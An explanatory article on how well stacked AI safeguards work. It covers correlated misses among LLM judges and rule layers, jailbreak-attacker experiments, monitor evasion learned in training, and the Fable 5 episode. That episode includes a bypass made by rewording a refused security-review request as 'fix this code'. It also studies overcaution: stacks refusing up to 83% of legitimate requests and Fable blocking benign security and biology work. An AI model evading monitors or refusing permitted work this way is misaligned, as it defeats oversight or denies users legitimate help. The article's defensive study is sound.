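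Knight and Leveson's result applied to one problem, in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it doesn't work. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that these critics had misstated what they had done. For safeguards, the main lesson is that using two separate teams doesn't establish independence.

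### Antivirus engines

Antivirus products are closer to AI safeguards than missile software is, because they try to recognize harmful material and a customer can run several at once. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used 1,599 pieces of malware collected over 178 days in 2008 by a network of honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. The website VirusTotal checked each piece with 32 antivirus engines daily for up to 30 days. The researchers excluded the six worst engines, which each failed on more than 10% of their checks, because including them would have exaggerated the benefit of combining products.

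None of the remaining 26 engines caught every sample on every day. But 80 of the 325 possible pairs did (about 25%), as did 52% of the groups of three and 73% of the groups of four. Any 15 engines together caught everything.

The engines still tended to miss the same samples. Ten of the 26 engines failed on 1% to 10% of checks, and the other 16 failed less often. Under the product rule, a pair could be expected to miss 0.1% or more only if both engines were among the worst ten, which allows at most 45 such pairs. The actual number was 131. Chance could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Combining the engines was worthwhile despite this overlap.

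Part of the benefit came from timing. These antivirus engines rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known malware that each vendor writes, and some vendors write them faster than others. A computer with two engines is exposed only until the faster vendor responds. Two AI classifiers could benefit in the same way if different teams update them at different speeds when a new jailbreak appears.

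Bishop and colleagues tested only the signature-matching part of each product, and only on files they knew to be malicious, so their results don't include the false alarms that extra engines might have caused. VirusTotal passed every sample on to all the vendors, which improved the engines during the study and may have made them more alike. No attacker in the study knew which engines to beat. The study is still one of the better sources on combining detectors. Bishop and colleagues say in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, another paper on the same data, that empirical evidence on whether diversity works is rare.

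### Language-model judges and a rule layer

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can delete a company's database with a single command, so developers add checks that run before the command does. Yang tested two kinds of check on the same 1,119 actions. One was a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other was a language-model judge, a general-purpose chat model that reads the action and gives a verdict. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each check could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person.

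The misses come from the 560 actions labeled as ones a check should block. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of those 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, they would both miss about 6 of the same actions, or 1.1%. They both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge. But the rule layer and Opus together missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. A developer who already had Opus and chose a second layer only by its miss rate would have picked Haiku, and the pair would have missed about four times as many dangerous actions as Opus with the rules.

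To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the average miss rate of the layers in the stack, that would produce the same joint miss rate. In symbols:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the kind of average that suits numbers one multiplies together. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, so n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3. The second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and Opus, n is about 2.1, slightly above 2 because they had 7 joint misses where independence predicts nearly 8.

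When layers have different miss rates, n is above 1 even if their misses overlap completely. Layers A and B from the invented example would count as 1.18 layers if B missed everything that A missed. Yang therefore reports this minimum value of n beside each result. It is mostly close to 1 for the pairs in the main results, and the comparison still holds after correcting for it.

Yang also scores every result in two ways, because it isn't obvious how to count an answer of "review". The figures so far count it as a catch, which makes sense if a person is available to decide and decides correctly. A strict count treats "review" as a miss, on the grounds that nothing has yet stopped the action. The strict count gives these results for all the stacks:

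| Stack | Dangerous actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The last row is based on two joint misses, so its count of 2.77 is very uncertain. The other rows are more informative, and in them four judges gave less protection than two independent layers would. On the strict count, any single judge combined with the rule layer missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

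Adding a judge from another company didn't help much either. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers on the strict count, about the same as pairs of Claude models. The correlations between judges were also similar to those Alotaibi, Ahmed and colleagues measured in a seven-layer stack against jailbreaks. Combining antivirus vendors helped more, perhaps because each vendor maintains its own list of signatures, while chat models from different companies interpret text in broadly similar ways.

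### Why accuracy alone didn't predict a layer's value

Yang's most useful experiment for a developer tests which layer to add to a stack of three judges. For each of the four ways to choose three judges out of four, Yang listed the dangerous actions that all three missed, counted how many of them a new layer would catch, and then added up the four counts. The same action can appear in more than one list, so the totals are good for comparing layers but don't count distinct actions.

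On the strict count, a fourth judge caught 22 of the missed actions and the rule layer caught 86. Yet on their own they had almost the same miss rate, 13.9% for the rule layer and 13.3% for the average judge. In one of the four stacks, the fourth judge caught nothing that the other three had missed.

The two other layers that Yang tried also show that a layer's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. One was an extra set of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count. But it caught no additional actions that a stack of three judges had missed, and nearly all of its new catches were actions that every judge had already caught. The other was a much weaker rule engine with only 50 patterns. It missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught 9 that the judges had missed.

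A new layer helps only by catching harmful requests that the existing layers miss, and those may be a small and unusual part of all harmful requests. Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, or 49%. A layer that missed 49% of all harmful actions, with misses completely independent of Haiku's, would have caught as many of Haiku's misses as Opus did, even though its miss rate when tested alone would have been nearly five times as high as Opus's.

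Yang could not determine why the judges miss the same actions. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used to estimate an action's difficulty and how Yang counted "review". The estimate of difficulty is crude, so we can't attribute the rest to a flaw the models share. Yang also tested tricks such as encoding a command. If anything, actions with such tricks fooled both judges less often.

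### How far the rule layer's advantage extends

The rule layer did well partly because two of the three sets of actions suited it. Yang built the rule layer, and all three sets came from the same project. The team had tuned the rules on one set of 300 actions, and it added a missing rule after testing them on a second set of 630. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these sets. They missed 52.9% of those in the third set, whose 189 actions involved cloud services, passwords, software supply chains and similar areas that the rules had not been designed to cover. This set contains only 87 of the 560 dangerous actions but accounts for 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses.

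On the strict count, a rule layer with a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the second set, but in only 1 of 12 on the third. A layer that misses half of what its partner misses is no better a partner than a second judge, even if its failures are independent. A developer who installs a list of rules and never updates it for new kinds of work should expect results closer to those on the third set.

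The evidence that the rules and the judges fail independently is weaker than it looks from the pooled results, and Yang doesn't claim to have shown independence. The correlations between the rules and the judges were near zero over all 560 actions, and none was statistically significant, but they were slightly positive within the second and third sets taken separately. Pooling can hide such a correlation if the rules struggle mostly with one set of actions and the judges with another. Yang had also planned a formal test of whether any remaining correlation was small enough to ignore, and the results didn't pass it. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation for most pairs.

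The results were less favorable on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky commands from another research team. The rule layer missed 431 of 558 commands, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale where 0 means that two layers' misses overlap as much as they can and 1 means that they are independent, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. A judge's misses still overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's, but the difference was smaller than in Yang's own data.

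The rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge also depends on whether a "review" answer counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other layers. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if these answers count as catches (the lenient count) and 9.8% if they count as misses (the strict count). On the lenient count, the rule layer's lead shrank from 86 against 22 to 31 against 21, and most of the rules' 31 came from the one stack without GPT-5.5. On the same count, all four judges together missed 5 actions, fewer than three of the four pairs that combined the rules with one judge. Yang lists five conclusions that the choice of scoring reversed or substantially weakened. A company whose reviewers respond quickly can reasonably use the lenient count. The strict count is more realistic if reviewers are overworked or if the agent goes ahead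 when an answer is late.

In Yang's tests, the opus judge received the actions in 112 batches, and the service answered 50 of them with the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the Opus 5 that Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the third set but only 32% in the first. Yang had planned to analyze only the majority version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions to analyze, so the main results include both versions. A developer who buys a judge as a service could have the same problem, and might not notice that a layer had changed without a record of which model answered each call.

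Changing the model can greatly alter a layer's behavior. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 legitimate ones. In a later run with fixed versions, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76, but the overlap between layers stayed much the same. On the strict count, each pair of judges in that run came to between 1.20 and 1.37 equivalent layers, and each pair with the rule layer came to between 1.88 and 2.18. The overlap between two kinds of layer may therefore be more stable than either one's miss rate, though Yang has tested only two kinds.

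The largest gap in Yang's evidence is that the dangerous actions were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can write a command that matches none of them. The rule layer then misses everything, and the joint miss rate rises to the judge's own, which was around 10% in Yang's tests even before anyone had tried to fool it.

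## Does an assembled stack behave as its parts predict?

Yang ran each check separately on the same list of actions, then worked out which actions a stack of them would have missed. That method is sound when every check reads the original action and only returns a verdict. But several common safeguards also add instructions to the prompt, rewrite it, or change which model answers, so the next layer may read something different from what it read when the developer tested it alone.

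Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards separately, then combined them and tested the whole stack with both attacks and legitimate requests. The stack let through more harmful requests than the separate tests predicted, and it refused far more legitimate ones. Their evidence that the layers interfere with each other is strong for the extra refusals but weak for the extra harmful requests that got through.

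### Seven safeguards around a small model

The main experiments used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because it is impossible to measure whether two layers fail together if they hardly ever fail. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model of the same size from Meta that refuses much more readily.

The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public test set that also contains 100 legitimate requests written as counterparts. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get a harmful answer to each harmful request in three independent runs, so each figure for harmful requests below comes from 300 attempts. The figures for legitimate requests count every request that got no proper answer, including the 8% that Vicuna refuses without safeguards.

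| Safeguard around Vicuna | What it does | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain very improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Text statistic | Blocks prompts with odd-looking text, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle probe | Reads Vicuna's activations halfway through the network | 73% | 26% |
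| Early probe | Reads Vicuna's activations near the start of the network | 75% | 15% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal reminder | Adds fixed instructions that encourage Vicuna to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Garble and vote | Scrambles some characters in four copies of the prompt, then goes with the majority of the answers | 65% | 20% |
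| All except the guard model | | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | | 2% | 83% |

Only the guard model stopped most of the attacks. Garbling and voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards showed no benefit beyond chance variation. The reminder and the early probe look slightly worse than no safeguard because the attacker searched longer when it faced a safeguard.

An AI grader decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers relabeled 618 answers, most of them cases the grader had found difficult, and judged more of them harmful than the grader had. Using the human labels raised each safeguard's miss rate by at most 6 points. Errors of that size would still leave the guard model in the lead, but they matter when comparing the other six safeguards.

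### Are the same topics vulnerable?

Alotaibi and Ahmed first asked whether the attacker could get past different layers on the same topics if it was allowed to write a new prompt for each layer. For the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, the correlation formula gave values from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a lot of shared weakness.

But the experiment also included several runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the results of these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, and the three correlations averaged to get 0.62 differed from each other by more than 0.026. So the experiment gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what appears when the same attack is run twice on the unprotected model.

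Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests. Vicuna answers some harmful requests often and others rarely, whatever safeguards the developer adds. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software, where separately built programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

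A developer therefore can't use these correlations to choose which layers to combine, because they mostly reflect Vicuna and the test set. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so the correlation between two runs of the attack was too unstable to use as a baseline.

### Do the layers fail on the same prompt?

Every layer in a real stack receives the same prompt, so the researchers tested each layer on the same 800 prompts. The prompts came from the attacker's searches against the seven safeguards and the unprotected model. The likelihood filter and the early probe missed exactly the same ones, giving a correlation of 1.

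This is because both passed all 800 prompts on to Vicuna, so both "failed" whenever Vicuna gave a harmful answer. The text statistic blocked only 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

A perfect correlation between two safeguards can thus mean that both are switched on but have no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the same prompts through the unprotected model, which reveals this immediately. This takes little effort, and most developers could do it. They ran this comparison only once, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

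Counting blocked prompts can also overstate a layer's protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have produced a harmful answer. The text statistic blocked only 295 but stopped many more attacks that would otherwise have worked. A layer's block rate on attack prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it adds to a model that already refuses most of them.

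### What got through the whole stack

To predict the assembled stack's miss rate from separate tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a request as getting through only if the attacker had beaten every layer on it, one layer at a time. They then attacked the assembled stacks directly:

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
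| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and text statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and reminder | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text statistic, and garble and vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone let through 9. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that the six additional safeguards helped.

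Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% together, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Based on the separate tests, the expected figure was 47%, so combining them gave less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. For the misses, most of the gap probably comes from the attacker's luck. The likelihood filter and the text statistic blocked almost nothing in these tests, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the separate tests predicted that together they would cut misses to 65%.

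If two safeguards do nothing, a separate attack on each succeeds on about 74% of requests, but not on quite the same ones, because the attack is partly random. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, both attacks succeed on only about 67%, so the method would predict that the two useless layers cut misses by 7 points. With six useless layers, a request would have to succeed in six separate runs. A rough calculation from the researchers' estimated spread of difficulty suggests this would happen for only about half of requests, close to the 47% they predicted for the real six-layer stack.

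A developer who attacks each layer separately and counts the attacks that get through all of them will overestimate the stack's protection, even if the layers never affect each other. On Llama 2, the separate tests predicted that the six-layer stack would let through 1.3% of attacks. It let through 6.3%, no better than the 5.3% for the refusal reminder alone. The full seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts on Llama 2, but the guard model alone had let through only 1.3%.

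### A second attacker changed which layer was best

The 3% figure for the guard model comes from tests with one attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a second automated attacker that worked differently and had about one thirtieth of the search budget. The second attacker got past the guard model in 58 of 300 attempts (19%), compared with 9 of 300 for the first.

The second attacker still failed in 81% of its attempts against the guard model, but it was weak in general and succeeded only 22% of the time on Vicuna with no safeguards. The guard model therefore prevented few successful attacks by this attacker.

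The refusal reminder, which was useless against the first attacker, cut the second attacker's success rate to 7%. A developer who looked only at the first attacker and removed everything except the guard model would have lost the layer that worked best against the second. This is evidence for defense in depth, and the paper gives it less attention than it deserves. It doesn't justify the whole stack, because the likelihood filter and the text statistic helped against neither attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed report the second attacker's results only for single layers, not for the assembled stack, so we don't know how much the reminder would have added to the guard model.

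### Refusals that no single layer produced

The attacker's luck can't explain the refusals of legitimate requests, because that test involved no search for a successful attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 100 legitimate requests to each safeguard and then to the assembled stack.

The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused 60 different requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, which were those 60 plus 23 that every safeguard had let through when tested alone. The gap was the same in all three runs.

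The 60 is as low as it is because the layers often wrongly refused the same requests. If they had refused requests independently of each other, they would have refused about 81 between them, but the assembled stack refused even more than that. On 400 further prompts from OR-Bench, a test set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, and the assembled stack refused 398 (99.5%).

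The most likely explanation is that the two safeguards that change what Vicuna reads both make legitimate questions look riskier. The refusal reminder adds instructions, and garble and vote replaces the prompt with damaged copies. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses any request whose apparent risk reaches 10. A legitimate question starts at 4, and each safeguard adds 4. The model would answer the question with either safeguard alone, because the risk is only 8, but would refuse it with both, because the risk reaches 12.

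If each layer reads the same text and only returns yes or no, a request that every layer accepts on its own will also get through all of them together. The 23 extra refusals are possible only because some layers changed the input or the context for others.

Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't remove the layers one by one to find which combination caused the extra refusals. They ran the stack without the guard model, and it still refused 82 requests where the separate tests predicted 56, so the guard model wasn't the cause. They suggest that the probes also contributed by reading activations that other layers had altered. That fits poorly with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original prompt before the reminder and the garbling take effect.

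The full stack is a bad trade for the developer. The guard model alone let through 3% of harmful requests and refused 26% of legitimate ones. Adding the other six safeguards raised refusals of legitimate requests to 83% and did not detectably reduce misses against the first attacker.

### How far this carries to production

An 83% refusal rate would make any product unusable, and no company runs a stack like this one. Both models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the models companies now sell. Llama 2 was so cautious that it refused half of the legitimate requests even without safeguards, and it refused all of them with the assembled stack. The legitimate requests were also harder than normal traffic, because their writers modeled them on harmful ones.

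The layers' settings made matters worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the text statistic and the two probes separately, so that each blocked about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. At that setting, the middle probe blocked 26% of the legitimate requests in JailbreakBench. The researchers didn't retune the layers after combining them. They also used a veto rule, under which any layer could issue a refusal that no other layer could overrule.

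A production cascade differs on each of these points. Its second stage can overrule the first, so adding it reduces refusals. In Anthropic's version, which now judges the question and answer together instead of separately, both stages also read the same exchange and neither rewrites it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

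Developers can also tune the system as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes, classifiers and combinations of the two, setting every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This meant that an extra stage couldn't lower the miss rate just by refusing more people. If a developer sets each layer's threshold separately, an extra layer might do that, even if none of the layers alters the text.

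But a cascade is usually only part of a production stack. Developers also add safety instructions to prompts, loosen the rules for verified users, and route flagged requests to weaker models. Each of these can change what another layer receives. For example, a probe that reads the stronger model's activations can't check an answer that the weaker model wrote. So the percentages from this experiment don't carry over to commercial systems, though there is the same reason to test those systems fully assembled.

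### Chosen combinations can work

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, reached a more favorable result by choosing their combinations carefully. They first ran 19 published attacks on models with no safeguards and picked five effective ones as representatives. They started with 15 safeguards, dropped those that most damaged the model's ordinary answers, and tested the rest, alone and in combination, against the five attacks.

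Two safeguards together often worked better than the stronger one alone. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, one input classifier reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 54%, another by 80%, and the two together by 87%. A stack of four classifiers, two on the input and two on the output, reduced it by 95%. Adding a written safety reminder and a fifth classifier raised the reduction to 97%.

Luo and Han also tried their recommended stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The stacks still stopped 85% to 100% of the attacks that had worked on the unprotected models. They refused 1.2% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the models refused without safeguards. The six-part stack's refusal rate of about 8% is a noticeable drawback on borderline questions, but it is far below 83%.

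The results probably differ mainly because the attackers did. Luo and Han chose attacks that work well against models with no safeguards, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker adapted to the safeguards it faced, and most of their layers then stopped nothing. A second layer can't improve on the first if neither blocks the attack. Luo and Han's results are better evidence about attacks that people copy from published work than about a determined attacker who studies the stack.

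They also chose the best safeguards at each stage before combining the stages. They acknowledge that this finds the best stack only if the stages don't affect each other, and a safeguard that rewrites the prompt may change how a classifier treats the answer. The best pair could therefore be two safeguards that look mediocre separately.

### The order of the layers

If one safeguard changes what another reads, swapping their order can change how the stack behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept the order of their seven layers fixed and warned that their results don't transfer to another order.

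In a small example from Luo and Han, one safeguard wraps the user's prompt in a reminder to behave responsibly, and another adds ten examples of refusals. Applying the reminder first reduced attack success by 21.9%, while applying the examples first reduced it by 30.5%. The second order also lowered the quality of ordinary answers more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%. Adding a third safeguard, a rewriting step, to the first order raised its reduction in attack success to 27.6%, still less than the two safeguards achieved in the second order. Luo and Han give no margin of error for these figures, so some of the difference could be chance.

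Order also matters when developers train safeguards into the model itself. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six training methods: two against harmful answers, two against leaking memorized data and two against stereotypes. They applied the methods in pairs, one after the other, to six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second method reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first method's protection.

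The clearest pattern involved one method of training against harmful answers. When Meng and colleagues applied it after either of the two methods of training against stereotypes, it undid 19% to 72% of the earlier improvement in all 12 cases. In the opposite order, the stereotype training weakened the protection against harmful answers in only 6 of 12 cases. A developer who tested only one order could misjudge whether the methods are compatible.

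Meng and colleagues' study shows that a new safeguard can damage protection against a different danger, so a developer needs to retest the old protections after each update. They trained each combination only once, so 57 of 144 isn't an estimate of how often conflicts would occur if someone repeated the work. Every pair combined methods against different dangers, so the study doesn't show whether two methods against the same danger would undermine each other.

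Training can also weaken a safeguard outside the model. Researchers have found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection while continuing the behavior the monitor was meant to catch.

### Side effects in computer security and agent memory

Network defenders have worried about similar side effects for years. Citing a 2015 paper by Soule and colleagues, Wendt (2019) writes in *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation* that defenders configure many defenses by hand, often without fully understanding how the defenses connect or what risks each one brings. Wendt adds that a new defense may have adverse side effects when combined with existing ones, and that some defenses add little security while giving attackers more to attack. These are plausible warnings from practitioners, but the article doesn't measure how often such side effects occur.

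In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested safeguards for an AI agent that stores memories of earlier conversations. An attacker could plant a false memory, so developers screen what the agent stores and what it later retrieves. Bhowmik ran four such safeguards on ordinary conversations without attacks, first separately and then together.

The combined stack behaved roughly as expected from its parts. It increased the number of tokens the model processed by 4.5%, the sum of the increases from the two safeguards that call a language model (1.5% and 3.0%). Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from stacking, although the tests were too small to detect a loss of one or two points. This is reassuring, but two of the four safeguards never blocked anything and a third blocked only three conversation turns in each run, so the layers had few chances to interact. Bhowmik says they may interact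 on traffic that triggers them more often.

Even those three blocked turns affected later ones. What the agent remembers depends partly on what came before, so blocking one turn changed the memories it stored afterwards. In one conversation, only 31% of the agent's answers still matched the unprotected agent's word for word. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because small differences in stored memories could shift a conversation's accuracy by up to 9 points even when no safeguard had blocked anything.

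Bhowmik's stack also broke when he first assembled it. Each safeguard was software wrapped around the next, and the one that checks retrieved memories was written to access the memory store directly. It had worked alone, but inside the stack it failed on every question. Bhowmik noticed because the program crashed, and he fixed it before the reported runs. If the safeguard had instead returned every memory unchecked, the stack would have kept answering questions without that check.

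## What do stacked safeguards cost legitimate users?

The seven-layer stack that refused 83% of legitimate requests was an extreme case, partly because its layers interfered with each other. But even without interference, adding layers increases refusals of legitimate requests, because any single layer can block a request, whether it is harmful or legitimate.

### How false refusals add up

Let fᵢ be the share of legitimate requests that layer i refuses on its own. If the layers make these mistakes independently, a legitimate request gets through all of them with a probability equal to the product of the (1 − fᵢ) terms. Then:

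false refusal rate of the stack = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

When the separate rates are small, the combined rate is almost their sum. Five independent layers that each refuse 0.2% of legitimate requests together refuse 0.996%. The rate would be 0.2% if all five refused the same requests and 1% if no two refused the same request. The stack's rate always lies between the largest fᵢ and the sum of all the fᵢ, unless some layers change the input that others receive, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, in which case it can exceed the sum.

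The more a new safeguard layer overlaps with existing ones, the less it helps against harmful requests and the less it burdens legitimate users, so a near copy of an existing classifier has little effect on either.

Refusals of legitimate requests look worse when we count requests instead of percentages, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100, are harmful. Each layer refuses 0.2% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. The last column below assumes that one in ten harmful requests is hard to recognize, with the miss rates from the earlier example of easy and hard requests.

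| Layers | Legitimate requests refused per day | Harmful requests missed per day, if misses are independent | Harmful requests missed per day, if some are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 59,900 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 79,800 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99,600 | 0.001 | 1.7 |

With five layers, the service refuses about 100,000 legitimate requests a day to stop at most 100 harmful ones. The fifth layer alone adds nearly 20,000 of those refusals. If some harmful requests are hard to catch, it stops about 0.7 more harmful requests a day, or one for roughly every 27,500 false refusals. If the layers' misses are independent, the fifth layer helps even less, because the first four let through only one harmful request every hundred days. A developer might still accept that many false refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent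 an insult.

### The same people get refused

Safeguard layers in a real service probably refuse many of the same legitimate requests, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave about software failures. Some legitimate requests look more suspicious than others, and most classifiers are more likely to flag a question about breaking into a server than one about cooking. This overlap lowers the total number of refusals but concentrates them on certain users.

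Suppose all the false refusals in the example fall on people doing security work, who send 1% of the traffic. Each layer then refuses 20% of their 100,000 daily requests. If the layers are independent within this group, five layers together refuse 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of those requests. The service's overall rate is 0.67%, lower than the 0.996% under full independence, so a developer who tracks only the overall rate would see an improvement even though security workers lose most of their requests.

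### What happens to review queues

A developer can send flagged requests to human reviewers instead of refusing them, but then the reviewers have to sort through the false positives. With one layer, the queue holds about 20,000 legitimate requests and 90 harmful ones, so about 1 flagged request in 220 is harmful. With five layers, the share falls to about 1 in 1,000. If each flag takes two minutes to review, five layers create about 3,300 hours of work a day, enough for more than 400 full-time reviewers.

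The queue gets much shorter if a second layer has to confirm each flag from the first. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, about 40 legitimate requests and 81 harmful ones would remain in the queue, but 19 harmful requests would get through instead of 10.

Developers can also rank the conversations waiting for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on its own models. After Claude answers, a short added instruction prompts it to assess the conversation and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

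A 1% rate on 10 million conversations would still mean about 100,000 false flags, so reviewers would depend heavily on the ranking. Because these flags come after the answer, a false one takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user. The flags also come too late to stop a harmful answer. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both classifiers missed.

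### Claude Fable 5: too strict and too loose in the same week

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block requests it knew were probably benign. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to slip through. It also means that a minor jailbreak may get the attacker only something harmless that the classifier had blocked out of caution.

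Security researchers complained about Fable's safeguards almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), said that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher in the article said that "even asking for a code review" triggered the safeguards. But Matt Suiche, who works at the security startup Tolmo, thought it better to catch too many people at launch and relax the rules later.

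On June 12, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

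Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

The two complaints are about nearly the same behavior. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report behind the order and described it to The Atlantic in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Given deliberately insecure code, Fable refused to "review the code for security issues". It complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", and some further manual steps followed. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work. Her view benefits Anthropic, which gave her the report, though she said the company wasn't paying her.

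If her description is right, Fable's safeguards refused a programmer who asked for a security review in plain words, but gave much of the same help to someone willing to try a second wording. A stricter classifier can have this effect whenever it reacts to how a request is worded, because honest users have less reason than attackers to keep rephrasing.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with an improved classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase. According to Anthropic, the technique had only enabled routine defensive work, so the new classifier can't have prevented much harm. It probably helped bring the model back, which benefits users, but this is different from the extra protection that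 defense in depth is meant to provide.

Anthropic launched Fable with even stricter biology safeguards, which blocked almost all biology questions and made them fall back to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company says it then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. In testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches what it should, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary.

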